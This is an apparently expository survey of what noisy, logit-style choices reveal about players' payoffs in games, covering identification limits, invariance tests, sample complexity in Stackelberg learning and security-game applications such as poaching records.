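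## What noisy choices reveal, and what they leave undetermined

An observer can infer from a player's mistakes how much worse the inferior actions are, provided that the player makes mistakes less often when they lose more payoff and the observer knows how the frequency depends on the loss. The logit model meets both conditions, so an observer who assumes it can calculate payoff differences from choice frequencies. An observer who assumes nothing about the errors learns nothing about payoffs from play in a single game.

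### From frequencies to payoff gaps

Write down the logit formula for two actions and divide one by the other. The sums in the denominators cancel, which leaves

log(P(A)/P(B)) = λ·(u(A) − u(B)),

where log is the natural logarithm. The player in the running example chooses A 69% of the time against a 60/40 opponent, and log(0.69/0.31) is 0.8. An observer who knows that λ is 8 divides and gets a gap of 0.1, the true value.

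The same division applies to actions that a rational player would never take. In a game from Wu and colleagues, the follower's two actions pay it 1 and 0.9 whatever the leader does. A follower with λ = 8 takes the inferior action 31% of the time, but would take it only about once in 1,300 choices if it paid 0.1. The leader can commit to an action that pays the leader 1.1 when the follower takes the better action and −99 when it takes the inferior one, or to an action that pays 0.9 and 100 in those cases. The first is better against a rational follower, but against the noisy one it loses about 30 on average, while the second gains about 32.

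A gap against one mix is still only an average over the opponent's actions. With d(L) and d(R) again standing for A's advantage over B against Left and against Right, a leader who commits to 60/40 and then to 50/50 sees A chosen 69% and 40% of the time, and can write

0.6·d(L) + 0.4·d(R) = 0.1,

0.5·d(L) + 0.5·d(R) = −0.05.

The solution is 0.7 and −0.8. Binary search against a best responder yielded only their ratio. Wu and colleagues prove that a leader with m actions needs m linearly independent mixes in general, however many actions the follower has. They assume that the leader sees the follower's exact choice probabilities. Estimating those from sampled moves takes more rounds.

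### What the ratio hides

Adding a constant to all of the follower's payoffs against Left doesn't change how the follower chooses, under either logit choice or best response. Of the m·n numbers in the follower's payoff table, we can therefore recover only m·(n − 1) differences. A leader can predict or steer the follower just as well without knowing these constants, but an observer can't learn from these choices whether the follower likes facing Left.

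Choices reveal less about immediate payoffs when players plan ahead. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies the inversion to sequences of decisions, where the log ratio gives the difference in long-run value, including expected later gains. Suppose someone pays a player a bonus for reaching a certain position and takes it back, with interest, at the next move. The immediate payoffs change, but the net effect on long-run value does not depend on what the player does, so the choices stay the same. The paper cites a 2021 proof that an observer can recover the immediate payoffs, up to a constant, by watching the same player in two environments where actions have sufficiently different consequences.

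Choice frequencies determine only the product of λ and the payoff gap, so λ = 8 with a gap of 0.1 and λ = 4 with a gap of 0.2 fit any amount of data equally well. *Blind Inverse Game Theory* (Virk, Amaglobeli and Syed, 2025) describes the two readings as a careful player with little at stake and a careless player with a lot at stake. The product is enough to predict the same player in the same kind of game, but it can't be used to compare how much two players care about an outcome.

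Virk and colleagues separate λ from the size of the payoffs by assuming that the observer knows the overall size. If the assumed size is wrong by some factor, the estimate of 1/λ is wrong by the same factor, but the estimates of relative payoffs are still correct. A leader who can pay the follower can estimate λ without this assumption. Suppose a bonus of 0.05 for choosing A raises A's share from 69% to 77%. The log ratio rises from 0.8 to 1.2, so the estimate of λ is 0.4 divided by 0.05, or 8. This works only if the payment doesn't change λ itself.

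### Errors that ignore the stakes

A trembling player who picks at random 62% of the time also produces a log ratio of 0.8, but this log ratio doesn't depend on the size of the gap. A leader can still learn the ratio of d(L) to d(R) by varying its mix and finding the point where the more popular action changes from B to A. Perfect best responses reveal the same information, so trembles only increase the number of observations each query takes.

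Errors can also depend on payoffs differently than in the logit. Goeree and colleagues point out that a mistake of 25 cents is unlikely in a decision about pennies and common in one about hundreds of dollars. They discuss Luce's power rule, in which the probability of an action is proportional to its expected payoff raised to some exponent (payoffs must be positive). Under this rule, the log of the ratio of two actions' probabilities is the exponent times the log of the *ratio* of their payoffs. Against the 60/40 opponent, A is worth 0.6 and B 0.5, and an exponent of 4.4 gives A its 69%.

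The 69% might also come from a crowd that makes no errors. Suppose that 69% of the players best respond to the leader's announced mix, and the other 31% are level-1 players who ignore the announcement, expect 50/50 and always choose B. The table shows what each explanation predicts if the leader changes the mix.

| Explanation of the 69% | A's share when Left has 50% | Left has 60% | Left has 80% |
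|---|---|---|---|
| Logit, λ = 8 | 40% | 69% | 96% |
| Logit, λ = 4, all payoffs doubled | 40% | 69% | 96% |
| Power rule, exponent 4.4 | 40% | 69% | 95% |
| Random picks 62% of the time | 31% | 69% | 69% |
| 69% best responders, 31% level-1 players | 0% | 69% | 69% |

One further mix is enough to distinguish the tremblers and the mixed crowd from the logit players. An observer who can follow individuals can identify the crowd more easily, since each person in it makes the same choice every time. The two logit rows agree at every mix. The power rule is nearly indistinguishable from them here, but it leaves different things undetermined. If everyone's payoffs rise by 1, the logit player still chooses A 69% of the time, while the power-rule player drops to 57%. So the constants are hidden because of the logit model, and the choices of a player with another kind of noise might reveal them. Goeree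 and colleagues cite an experiment by Laury and Holt (2002) in which choices became no less variable as the stakes rose from several dollars to several hundred, which favours the power rule over a logit with fixed λ.

### Free errors fit any behaviour

All these models specify the distribution of errors in advance, whereas the general form of QRE requires only that the errors average zero. Haile and colleagues proved that this requirement rules out no behaviour in a single game, and the proof is short when each player has two actions.

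Suppose A is better than B by some amount g, and the player chooses A with probability p, where p is any number strictly between 0 and 1. Let the error on A always be zero. Let the error on B be

2g with probability 1 − p, and −2g·(1 − p)/p with probability p.

These average zero. The player chooses B whenever B's error exceeds g, which happens with probability 1 − p, so A's share is exactly p. With g = 0.1 and p = 5%, B's error is 0.2 on 95% of occasions and −3.8 on the rest, and the player takes the worse action 19 times out of 20. (If the two actions are equally good, any positive number can replace 2g.)

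Applying the same construction to every player gives an equilibrium. Suppose the player in the zero-sum game chooses A 5% of the time and the opponent chooses Left 60% of the time. These observed frequencies determine both players' expected payoffs, and the opponent's is 0.425 higher from Left than from Right. If the error on Right is 0.85 with probability 40% and about −0.57 otherwise, the opponent chooses Left 60% of the time. Each player is then responding, with errors, to the other's actual behavior, which is all the definition requires.

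The errors for A and B have different distributions in the first construction, but Haile and colleagues give a second in which they have the same one. It uses a circle of circumference 4, with its points labelled from −2 to 2. A's error is a point drawn uniformly at random, and B's error is the point 0.2 further round, so both are uniform between −2 and 2. On 95% of draws, B's error is larger by 0.2, which is enough to overcome A's lead, and the player chooses B. On the other 5%, the shift crosses the join in the circle, B's error is smaller by 3.8, and the player chooses A. Changing the circumference gives any other share. QRE usually assumes that errors are independent across actions and identically distributed, and dropping either assumption is enough to make it unfalsifiable in one game.

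The result is a bigger problem for inferring payoffs than for testing the model. If any behaviour is consistent with known payoffs, then observing behaviour cannot rule out any payoffs, and Haile and colleagues stress that this goes beyond partial identification. A share of 69% is compatible with B being better by 10, and more observations with the same mix of choices would not rule that out.

Logit QRE restricts behaviour, but sometimes only slightly. Haile and colleagues examine a game from McKelvey and Palfrey's original paper in which each player has three actions. Once λ is high enough, each player almost never uses one of them. As λ rises further, the equilibria cover nearly every split between the other two that gives the Nash action at least half. A close fit in that game therefore shows little more than that the players avoided the rarely used action.

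### Preferences and the rule of choice

Behaviour is just as ambiguous when there is only one person and no game. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) models a person as a reward function, which records what the person wants, and a planner, which is any rule that turns rewards into behaviour. Even if an observer knows exactly how the person would behave in every situation, any reward function is still possible, because a planner could produce that behaviour whatever the reward is.

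In the running example, someone who picks A against a 60/40 opponent and B against a 50/50 one may be maximising the payoffs. They may instead be minimising the payoffs with all the signs reversed, or following a habit without wanting anything. Watching them play more games does not show which explanation is right, because each can explain their choices in every game.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring the simplest explanation would not lead us to the one most people would find sensible, with recognisable desires and a list of human biases. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward. Any explanation has to reproduce the behaviour, so none can be much shorter than a description of the behaviour, and the habit explanation is hardly longer than that. The sensible explanation is longer than the habit explanation,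 and about as long as the version that reverses both its planner and its reward, since the reversal adds only two minus signs. The weakness of this argument is that program length depends on the programming language. Armstrong and Mindermann concede that in a contrived language the sensible explanation would be the shortest. They argue only that this would not happen in a reasonable language, and there is no agreed definition of a reasonable language.

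In the logit model, too, reversing both a player's preferences and the sign of λ leaves the choice probabilities unchanged. A player with λ = −8 who gains 0.1 less from A than from B chooses A 69% of the time, the same as a player with λ = 8 who gains 0.1 more from A. Analysts exclude the first case by requiring λ to be positive, since no record of choices could rule it out.

Less perverse readings cause the same trouble. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) considers people who compare two options at a time, and writes the log ratio of their choices as

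attention × (difference in value) + default,

where the default is a pull towards one option regardless of its value. Any values fit any comparison data if the defaults are free. The log ratio of 0.8 could be an attention of 8 and a gap of 0.1 in A's favour, or the same attention, a gap of 0.1 in B's favour, and a default of 1.6 towards A. Without defaults, but with a separate level of attention for each pair, the data reveal which of two options the person prefers and not by how much, just as trembles do.

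Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the observer has to bring in outside assumptions, and note that people do this all the time when they agree that somebody is acting irrationally. Some assumptions can still be better than others under their theorem. An experimenter who pays subjects in cash can reasonably assume that they prefer more cash to less. That assumption rules out both the mirror image and the person who wants nothing, so what remains to be learned is how the subjects choose.

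### Restricting the errors

Goeree and colleagues answered an early version of the non-falsifiability theorem by putting conditions on the choice probabilities themselves. In a regular QRE, every action has a positive probability, and the probabilities change smoothly with expected payoffs. An action becomes more likely when its payoff rises and the others stay the same. Better actions are also more likely than worse ones, a condition they call monotonicity.

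These conditions can rule out most combinations of choice probabilities. In one version of matching pennies, Row wins when the two choices match and Column wins when they differ. A win pays 1 and a loss costs 1, except that Row gets 9 when both choose the first option. In the Nash equilibrium, Row chooses the first option half the time and Column chooses it a sixth of the time. In a regular QRE, Row must choose it at least half the time and Column between a sixth and half of the time. One sixth of all possible combinations of the two probabilities meet these requirements.

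With monotonicity, an observer who does not know the payoffs can again infer from a 69% share for A that A is better, but not by how much. However, ordinary-looking errors can violate monotonicity. Goeree and colleagues consider three options worth 1, 2 and 3, with independent, normally distributed errors that average zero. If the error on the first option has a variance of 10 and the other two errors are tiny, the first option is chosen about a quarter of the time and the second almost never, although the second is worth more. Goeree and colleagues knew of no systematic evidence that people behave like this.

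Velez and Brown (2019), in *The paradox of monotone structural QRE*, show that adding monotonicity to the usual model of random payoff errors can also exclude too much. In their example, a player has three actions, and the payoff gap between the best and the middle one is twice the gap between the middle one and the worst. Suppose the player chooses them 62%, 35% and 3% of the time. This behaviour is monotone, because better actions are more likely. But under the logit, the ratio of the best action's probability to the middle one's must be the square of the middle-to-worst ratio, or about 136, and the actual ratio is 1.8. Velez and Brown prove that changing the error distribution does not solve the problem. Once some player has three actions, no family of such models can guarantee monotone behaviour and also account for all monotone behaviour. The problem does not arise when each player has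 two actions.

To get from the order of the payoffs to their sizes, the observer needs something close to the logit itself. Pitis (2026), in *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality*, gives a derivation that goes back to Luce. Assume that the ratio of two actions' probabilities depends only on the gap between their payoffs, through some increasing function r, and not on what else is available. The ratio of A to B times the ratio of B to C has to equal the ratio of A to C, so

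r(d₁)·r(d₂) = r(d₁ + d₂)

for all gaps d₁ and d₂. Only exponential functions satisfy this, and they give the logit. With just two actions there is no third to impose the condition, and any increasing function would do.

Pitis proposes this as a principle for designing programs, whereas Luce wanted to describe people, who are known to violate it. If the running player is given a third action that is an exact copy of B, a logit player with λ = 8 would choose A 53% of the time instead of 69%. A person who sees that the copies are the same would more likely keep choosing A 69% of the time and split the rest between the two copies. An observer who then applied the logit inversion to A and one copy of B would infer a gap of 0.19, when the true gap is 0.1.

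### Holding the errors fixed while the game changes

Haile and colleagues suggest a different remedy, which is to let the errors have any distribution that stays the same from game to game. They call this invariance. The player chooses A when the difference between the two errors is less than A's lead, so with a fixed distribution A's share can never fall as its lead grows. The odd errors that made the player choose A 5% of the time at a lead of 0.1 would also make the player choose A 5% of the time when it trails by 0.05, and always once it leads by more than 0.2. QRE with invariant errors could not explain a player who chose A 5% of the time when it was ahead and 40% of the time when it was behind.

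Melo, Pogorelskiy and Shum (2016), in *Testing the Quantal Response Hypothesis*, work out what invariance implies for any number of actions. For a pair of games that differ only in payoffs, each player must satisfy

Σ (u′(a) − u(a))·(P′(a) − P(a)) ≥ 0,

where the sum runs over the player's actions, u and P are expected payoffs and choice probabilities in one game, and u′ and P′ are those in the other. Probability has to move, on balance, towards the actions whose payoffs have risen most. Similar inequalities link longer cycles of games. An analyst can check them without choosing an error distribution, but has to know the payoffs.

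Hoelzemann, Webb and Xie (2024), in *Non-Parametric Identification and Testing of Quantal Response Equilibrium*, show that invariance can do much more. Their experimenter knows the cash prizes but not what the cash is worth to each player or how the errors are distributed, and can recover both. Let F be the distribution function of B's error minus A's, so that A's share is F(A's lead), and let q be the probability that the opponent plays Left. Inverting F gives

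F⁻¹(P(A)) = d(R) + (d(L) − d(R))·q.

The experimenter now changes the opponent's prizes and leaves the player's alone. The opponent's behaviour shifts, so q changes, while d(L) and d(R) stay the same. The right-hand side is therefore linear in q, and equal changes in q produce equal changes in F⁻¹. Suppose A's share is 40%, 69% and 88% when q is 50%, 60% and 70%. Then F⁻¹ rises by the same amount from 40% to 69% as from 69% to 88%. Once the experimenter has fixed the values of F⁻¹ at two shares, the values of q determine it at every other observed share, which reveals the shape of F. Here the log ratios are −0.4, 0.8 and 2.0, which rise in equal steps, as logit errors require. A third share of 80% would have ruled out logit errors.

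Fixing the two values amounts to choosing a unit and a zero. The unit is arbitrary because utility has no natural scale, so λ is still confounded with the scale of the payoffs. The experiment's design can supply the zero. Suppose a player in matching pennies earns 16 for winning and 8 for losing, whichever action they choose. If the opponent plays each action half the time, the player's two actions are equally good, no matter how the player values money. Choosing one action more than half the time against this opponent therefore reveals a default, such as a habit of picking whatever is at the top of the screen. This lets the experimenter separate defaults from values, which comparison data alone could not do.

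If the experimenter then changes the player's own prizes, the line in q changes too, but the recovered F must be the same wherever the observed shares overlap. If it is not, the data reject the model. The rejection does not show which part of the model failed, because the argument assumes expected-utility preferences and correct beliefs about q as well as fixed errors. Hoelzemann and colleagues cite a result by Norets and Takahashi (2013) that, in one-person choices without uncertainty, even partial identification of the error distribution is impossible unless the analyst restricts the payoffs. In the game, the opponent's known probabilities supply that restriction, which makes the argument possible.

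The evidence for invariance is mixed. Haile and colleagues observe that experimenters usually estimate a new λ for each treatment. They cite one study of auctions that formally tested a fixed distribution and rejected it, and others in which errors seemed to grow or shrink with the payoffs. However, a single distribution accounted for how behaviour changed across versions of the traveller's dilemma. Hoelzemann and colleagues extend their method to a weaker assumption, under which a player's errors may depend on the player's own payoffs but not on the opponent's. This allows for people who make larger errors when more of their own money is at stake.

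### Recovering a whole game

An observer who has only one game to watch must fall back on assumptions about its payoffs. Liao, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding Rewards in Competitive Games*, study zero-sum games with logit errors and a known λ. The inversion gives one linear equation for each action beyond the first, or m + n − 2 in all when the players have m and n actions. For the first player's action a they read

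Σ y(b)·(Q(a,b) − Q(1,b)) = log(x(a)/x(1)) / λ,

where Q is the first player's payoff matrix, x and y are the two players' choice probabilities, and the sum runs over the opponent's actions b. The opponent's equations have the same form with the sign reversed. Unless both players choose uniformly at random, these equations rule out the matrix of zeros that fits every Nash equilibrium.

There are still too few equations. A game with ten actions on each side has 100 payoffs and 18 equations, and the running example has four payoffs and two equations. Liao and colleagues therefore assume that every payoff is a weighted sum of d known features, with unknown weights. They prove that a single QRE determines the weights if and only if the matrix of coefficients has rank d, so d can be at most m + n − 2. This rank condition means that any change in the weights alters some expected payoff gap between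 a player's actions. In the running example, an observer who already knew the payoffs against Right could solve the two equations for the payoffs against Left, 1 and 0.3.

When λ is unknown, Virk and colleagues need the same rank condition, the known overall size of the weights, and at least one player who is not choosing uniformly at random. In ordinary matching pennies, with equal prizes, the QRE is 50/50 for both players at every λ, so their choices reveal neither how careful they are nor how much they have at stake.

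An observer who can intervene does not need features. *Learning to Recommend in Unknown Games* (Alanqary, Baba and colleagues, 2026) studies a moderator, such as a route-planning service, that privately suggests an action to each player and sees whether the player follows it. The players know how the moderator generates its suggestions, so each player can also infer something from a suggestion about what the others are likely to do. In the paper's version of quantal response, a player may switch to any action that is at least as good as the suggested one. The moderator can then learn almost any game that has no weakly dominated actions, up to the usual hidden constants and a scale for each player. If players always switch to the best action, the moderator sometimes cannot learn the game. The paper constructs two different games, with four actions for one player and two for the other, that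 produce identical best responses to every possible suggestion.

In the running example, the extra action C is best only when the probability of Left is between 0.532 and 0.534. A and B are equally good at 0.5333, but C is better than both there, so best responses never reveal that point. The point matters because its position, two thirds of the way from 0.532 to 0.534, shows that A's lead over C grows twice as fast as C's lead over B. A moderator can locate it by binary search, suggesting B and watching whether the player ever switches to A. Repeating this for every pair of actions gives each pair's payoff differences up to a scale. The scales must agree because the difference between A and B plus the difference between B and C equals the difference between A and C.

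The moderator in this scheme uses only the set of actions that players sometimes take, not how often they take them. The moderator therefore doesn't need to know λ, but the scheme depends on players never switching to something worse than the suggestion. An ordinary logit player takes every action now and then, so the set would always contain every action, and the moderator would have to go back to counting frequencies.

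## How many observations it takes to learn a noisy player's payoffs

An observer can predict a player's behaviour in a familiar situation by counting their past choices. If the player in the running example has chosen A in 69% of many rounds against a 60/40 opponent, then 69% is a good forecast for further rounds against that opponent. This method doesn't assume the player is rational, only that their behaviour stays the same. But the observer can't use these counts alone to predict behaviour in a new situation, such as against an opponent who plays Left 80% of the time. For that, the observer has to infer the player's payoffs from their choices, which requires a model of the player's mistakes.

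Payoffs also take more data to learn than frequencies do. Under logit choice, a payoff gap is proportional to the logarithm of a ratio of frequencies, so each frequency must have a small relative error. Suppose a player takes an action 1% of the time and the observer estimates 2%. The forecast is off by only one percentage point, but the log ratio is off by 0.7, which makes the estimated payoff gap wrong by almost 0.09 at λ = 8. If the action never appears in the sample, the estimated gap is infinite.

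### Measuring one payoff gap

A calculation from the logit formula shows how the number of observations depends on λ. Let g be the gap between two actions and p the probability of choosing the better one, and suppose the observer knows λ. A small rise in g raises p by λp(1 − p) times as much. After N independent choices, the observed share has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/N). Dividing this by λp(1 − p) gives the standard error of the estimated gap,

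1 / √(N·λ²·p(1 − p)).

The Fisher information in one observation is λ²p(1 − p). The factor λ² grows as the player becomes more sensitive to payoffs, while p(1 − p) shrinks as the player becomes more predictable. The table applies the formula to a gap of 0.1 and a target standard error of 0.02.

| λ | Share of the better action | Information per observation | Observations needed |
|---|---|---|---|
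| 1 | 52% | 0.25 | About 10,000 |
| 8 | 69% | 13.7 | 183 |
| 24 | 92% | 43.9 | 57 |
| 100 | 99.995% | 0.45 | About 5,500, but the formula fails |

At λ = 100, the inferior action, B, would appear about once every 22,000 rounds on average, or 0.25 times in 5,500 choices. Most samples of that size would contain no B, and the approximation behind the formula breaks down. An observer who saw 5,500 choices of A and none of B could say with 95% confidence that the gap was at least 0.075, but could put no upper limit on it.

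For a given gap, the information is highest when λ times the gap is about 2.4. Some noise helps the observer because a player with too little almost never errs, but a player with too much chooses almost at random.

At a fixed λ, larger payoff gaps take more observations to estimate. In Wu and colleagues' game with a dominated action, the gap is 0.1, so at λ = 8 the leader needs 183 responses to estimate it with a standard error of 0.02. A gap of 0.9 would take about 52,000. But the leader needs much less precision to decide what to do. The commitment that is best against a rational follower stops being best once the follower takes the inferior action more than about once in 1,000 choices, which at λ = 8 means any gap below about 0.86. At a gap of 0.1 the follower takes it 31% of the time, so the leader can tell within a few dozen rounds that the gap is below that threshold.

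Trembles never help in this way, because the extra observations they require only cancel the noise. If a player picks at random 10% of the time, a leader searching for the player's point of indifference can repeat each query three times and take the majority answer, which is right 99.3% of the time. A ten-step binary search then takes 30 observations instead of 10. If the player picks at random 62% of the time, each query needs about 35 repeats to be 99% reliable.

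### Learning a whole payoff table

A leader with m actions who sees the exact choice probabilities of a follower with n actions needs m linearly independent mixes, since each mix gives n − 1 log ratios and there are m·(n − 1) payoff differences to recover. Wu and colleagues look for the payoffs that minimise

Σ [ log Σ exp z(j,t) − Σ y(j,t)·z(j,t) ],

where the outer sum runs over the mixes t and the inner sums over the follower's actions j. Here y(j,t) is the probability of action j against mix t, and z(j,t) is λ times the expected payoff that the candidate table gives to j against that mix. Minimising this expression is the same as choosing the payoffs that make the observed choices most likely. The expression is convex, so a solver cannot get stuck in a false minimum. All the tables that reach the minimum differ only by the usual hidden constants.

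In practice the leader sees one action per round. Wu and colleagues prove that the number of rounds is then of the order of

m·log(mn/δ) / (ρ·ε²).

Here δ is the probability of failure that the leader tolerates, and ρ is the smallest positive probability with which the follower takes any action against any of the mixes the leader uses. After this many rounds, the recovered table is within ε/λ of the true one with probability at least 1 − δ, so ε sets the accuracy. The distance between the tables is the average absolute error over all m·n entries, after adding to each row the constant that brings it closest to the true row.

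In the proof, the leader estimates every choice probability to within a relative error of about ε, which takes on the order of log(mn/δ)/(ρε²) rounds for each mix. The factor 1/ρ appears because an action with probability ρ is played in only that fraction of the rounds. Taking logarithms turns the relative error into an absolute error of about ε, and dividing by λ gives a payoff error of about ε/λ. With ten actions on each side, δ = 0.05, ε = 0.1 and ρ = 0.05, the theorem's formula gives about 150,000 rounds in total, times a constant it leaves unspecified. At λ = 8, the average payoff error would be about 0.0125.

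To compare different values of λ, the leader should hold the payoff error fixed at some e by setting ε = λe. The denominator of the bound then becomes ρλ²e², where ρλ² plays the same role as λ²p(1 − p) in the two-action calculation. A higher λ lowers the bound by increasing λ² but raises it by reducing ρ. Wu and colleagues describe ρ as of order 1/n for typical boundedly rational players. But if payoffs lie between 0 and 1, ρ can be as low as 1/(1 + (n − 1)·exp(λ)). With ten actions, that is about one in 27,000 at λ = 8 and one in 80 million at λ = 16. The number of rounds is therefore polynomial in the numbers of actions when λ is fixed, but in the worst case it grows exponentially with λ.

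Even so, this is far fewer queries than rational followers can require, since for them the number can grow exponentially with the number of actions. Rational followers whose payoffs vary from round to round are harder still to learn about. *Learning in Bayesian Stackelberg Games With Unknown Follower's Types* (Bollini, Bacchiocchi and colleagues, 2026) proves that a leader who knows nothing about their possible payoffs and sees only their actions cannot guarantee that its average shortfall from the best commitment will vanish over time.

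Wu and colleagues also prove a matching lower bound for estimating the frequencies. They construct a family of followers who each take all but one of their actions rarely. One of these rare actions, which differs between followers, has probability (1 + 3ε)ρ, and the other rare actions each have probability ρ. Identifying the slightly more frequent action takes on the order of log(n/δ)/(ρε²) observations, so no method can estimate every frequency to the required relative accuracy with fewer. The bound doesn't settle whether keeping the average payoff error small takes as many, since a large error on one rare action makes little difference to an average over a big table.

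The algorithms take λ as an input, and Wu and colleagues suggest taking its value from experiments with people, two of which yielded an estimate of 7.6. A wrong value would rescale the recovered payoff gaps but would not make predictions for the same follower less accurate.

A leader may also want to use the recovered payoffs against a follower who best responds, but a small error in the payoffs can change the predicted response. Wu and colleagues measure this risk with the inducibility gap σ. For each follower action, they find the leader's mix that makes the action better than all the others by the widest margin, and σ is the smallest of these margins. In the running example, the widest margins are 0.7 for A and 0.8 for B, so σ is 0.7. Adding the action C, which always pays 0.534, lowers σ to about 0.0007. If the errors in the recovered table add up to at most ε, and σ is above 5ε, the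 leader can get within 6ε/(σ − 2ε) of the best possible payoff by shifting a little probability from the mix that looks best towards the mix that gives the desired response its widest margin. This guarantee does not cover the game with the dominated action, where σ is −0.1.

### Choosing which mixes to play

Wu and colleagues call their basic algorithm PURE because it uses only the leader's m pure strategies. It plays each of them many times, counts the responses and fits the payoffs. Mixes that resemble each other can magnify errors. In the running example, recovering A's advantage against Left from play at 60/40 and 50/50 means computing

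d(L) = 5 × (gap at 60/40) − 4 × (gap at 50/50),

which multiplies any error in the measured gaps by four or five. With pure strategies, the measured gaps are d(L) and d(R) themselves. Pure strategies also have practical advantages. Followers do not have to work out the leader's probabilities, and a platform that cannot keep changing its prices needs to try only a few.

The drawback is that gaps are often widest against pure strategies, so the follower rarely errs. The next table shows how many observations, split equally between two mixes, a leader would need to reduce the standard errors of d(L) and d(R) to 0.02. The numbers come from the Fisher information formula.

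| Probability of Left in the two mixes | Observations at λ = 2 | Observations at λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% and 0% (PURE) | 8,900 | 47,000 |
| 60% and 50% | 307,000 | 21,000 |
| 75% and 35% | 23,000 | 4,000 |

At λ = 2, the pair of pure strategies requires the fewest observations of the three pairs. At λ = 8, it requires the most, because the player chooses A 99.6% of the time against Left and 0.2% of the time against Right. Mixes that play Left 75% and 35% of the time then require far fewer observations, since they are far apart but the player still makes mistakes 7% and 10% of the time.

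PURE-Exp, a variant for more rational followers, searches for such mixes by trial and error, starting with the pure strategies. If the responses to one of them concentrate on a single action, it replaces that strategy with an equal blend of itself and a randomly drawn mix, discards the old counts and starts again. In the running example, a leader who always played Left would switch to playing Left between 50% and 100% of the time.

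Wu and colleagues tested both algorithms on randomly generated games, usually with ten actions for each player. They had no access to the human data sets from security research, which in any case contain too few observations and do not let the learner choose the queries. With ten million queries, PURE's error rose with the number of actions for either player. They describe the growth in m as almost linear and say their theorem predicts this, but for a fixed number of queries the theorem's bound grows only with the square root of m. In the same games, 1/ρ grew roughly in proportion to n, which supports their assumption about typical followers.

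In the experiments, λ ranged from 0.5 to 16, and PURE learned the payoffs across the whole range. The error fell more slowly at low λ, as the theorem predicts, and varied more from game to game at high λ, especially in the first half of the run. PURE also learned more slowly when the follower's best response to each leader action beat the alternatives by a wider margin. PURE-Exp reduced the error for more rational followers, but it also performed worse as λ rose further.

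In another comparison, PURE divided a million observations among ten pure strategies, while other learners divided theirs among 100 to 10,000 random mixes. PURE was much more accurate, especially at low λ. Learners using 100,000 or a million random mixes did even worse, but Wu and colleagues had to switch to a weaker optimisation method at that scale, which may explain part of the difference. All the simulated followers chose exactly according to the logit formula, and the algorithms knew their λ. The simulations therefore show how quickly the method works when the model is right, but not whether real followers fit the model.

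A leader can also calculate the most informative query instead of searching for it at random. In *Active Inverse Methods in Stackelberg Games with Bounded Rationality*, Chen, Lei and colleagues (2025) have the leader re-estimate the follower's costs after every response, then take the action with the highest Fisher information under the current estimate. With several unknowns the information is a matrix, and they try three ways of ranking matrices: by trace, by determinant (which favours a small joint confidence region), and by smallest eigenvalue (which favours whatever the leader knows least about). In a simulated 20-round game with three unknown cost parameters, all three criteria gave less scattered estimates across 50 runs than random queries did.

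Informative queries can worsen the outcome for a leader who has a stake in the game. In a second algorithm, the leader minimises its expected cost minus a bonus for information that shrinks to zero over time. In 300 simulated runs of 100 rounds, this leader got closer to its best action in the early rounds than one that never explored, but the difference later disappeared.

Chen and colleagues prove that the estimates converge to the true parameters, but they leave open how large the error is after a finite number of rounds. Their proof also assumes that any single leader action, repeated often enough, would distinguish the true parameters from all others. This assumption fails for an unknown payoff table. In the running example, infinitely many pairs of d(L) and d(R) produce the same choice probabilities at 60/40, so a leader who settled on that mix would never tell them apart.

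Their simulated game also shows that noise does not always help. The follower chooses quantities from a continuous range, and its responses are normally distributed around the best response with variance proportional to 1/λ. The best response changes smoothly with the unknown costs, and the leader knows the rest of the follower's cost function, so a few responses from a perfectly rational follower would be enough to work out those costs. Every increase in λ makes learning easier by reducing the noise. Noise helps in Wu and colleagues' games because the follower has only a few discrete actions, and a best response doesn't show how much better it is than the alternatives.

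### Attackers in security games

Park rangers have years of records of patrols and poaching, but they cannot easily run experiments on poachers. Sinha, Kar and Tambe (2015), in *Learning Adversary Behavior in Security Games*, ask how many such records a defender needs in order to predict attacks. Their defender protects target i with probability x(i), and the attacker chooses target i with a probability proportional to

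exp(w·x(i) + c(i)),

where w measures how strongly protection deters the attacker and c(i) how attractive the target is. This is logit choice with λ absorbed into w and c, so the defender does not need to know it.

Each record pairs a defender strategy with an attack, and some fixed but unknown process generates the strategies. The defender wants to predict attacks on further records from the same process almost as well as the best model of this form could. With T targets, a sufficient number of records is of the order of

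(1/α²)·(log(1/δ) + T·log(T/α)),

where α is the excess prediction error, measured in log-likelihood. Sinha and colleagues also consider a much more flexible model, which assumes only that the log ratios of attack probabilities never change too abruptly as protection changes. The term T·log(T/α) then becomes T^(T+1)/α^T. With ten targets and α = 0.1, it rises from about 46 to 10²¹. These are upper bounds that hold for any data-generating process, and real data can be much kinder.

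Sinha and colleagues tested both models on records from Queen Elizabeth National Park in Uganda. Rangers logged 655 poaching attacks there in 2012, and the data divided the park into 2,423 one-square-kilometre cells. The flexible model predicted the number of attacks in each cell best, with an error of 2.15, compared with 2.47 for the model above and 2.9 for a simpler version with the same few weights for every cell. In 99 of 100 random splits of the data, the errors stayed below these figures. In an online experiment with 16 defender strategies and about 40 attacks on each, the flexible model did worse than the simple one. Sinha and colleagues attributed this to the small sample and to poachers behaving in more complicated ways than the online participants.

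The park data also show roughly how quickly more records help. When the task was only to predict whether a cell would suffer an attack, the simple model's error fell from 2.81 with a quarter of the data to 1.8 with all of it. Sinha and colleagues report a good fit to a curve in 1/√N, where N is the number of records. But quadrupling the data reduced the error by only 36%, whereas an error strictly proportional to 1/√N would have halved. They expected two more years of records to reduce it to no less than 1.64. Some error would therefore probably remain however many records the rangers collected, which is unsurprising because patrols miss some attacks and the animal counts are incomplete.

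A model can predict attacks accurately and still lead the defender to a poor strategy. If the defender has used one poor strategy for years, a model fitted to the records can predict further attacks very well but be wrong about how attackers would respond to every other strategy. A defender who uses the model to choose a new strategy relies on those other predictions. To guarantee a good choice, Sinha and colleagues have to assume that the records include strategies close to the truly best one and close to the one the model recommends. They advise collecting responses to many different strategies instead of many responses to a few.

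*Three Strategies to Success* (Haghtalab, Fang and colleagues, 2016) shows that the defender may need only three strategies, none of which has to be good. It uses the same logit model but allows each of the n targets its own sensitivity to protection, so the attacker's payoff from target i is w(i)·x(i) + c(i). One of the constants can be set to zero without affecting behaviour, which leaves 2n − 1 unknowns. Each defender strategy gives n − 1 log ratios, so two strategies give 2n − 2 equations, one too few, and a third gives enough. Wu and colleagues' leader needs m mixes because any of its actions can affect the follower's payoff from any response, whereas here protecting one target does not change the attacker's payoff from the others.

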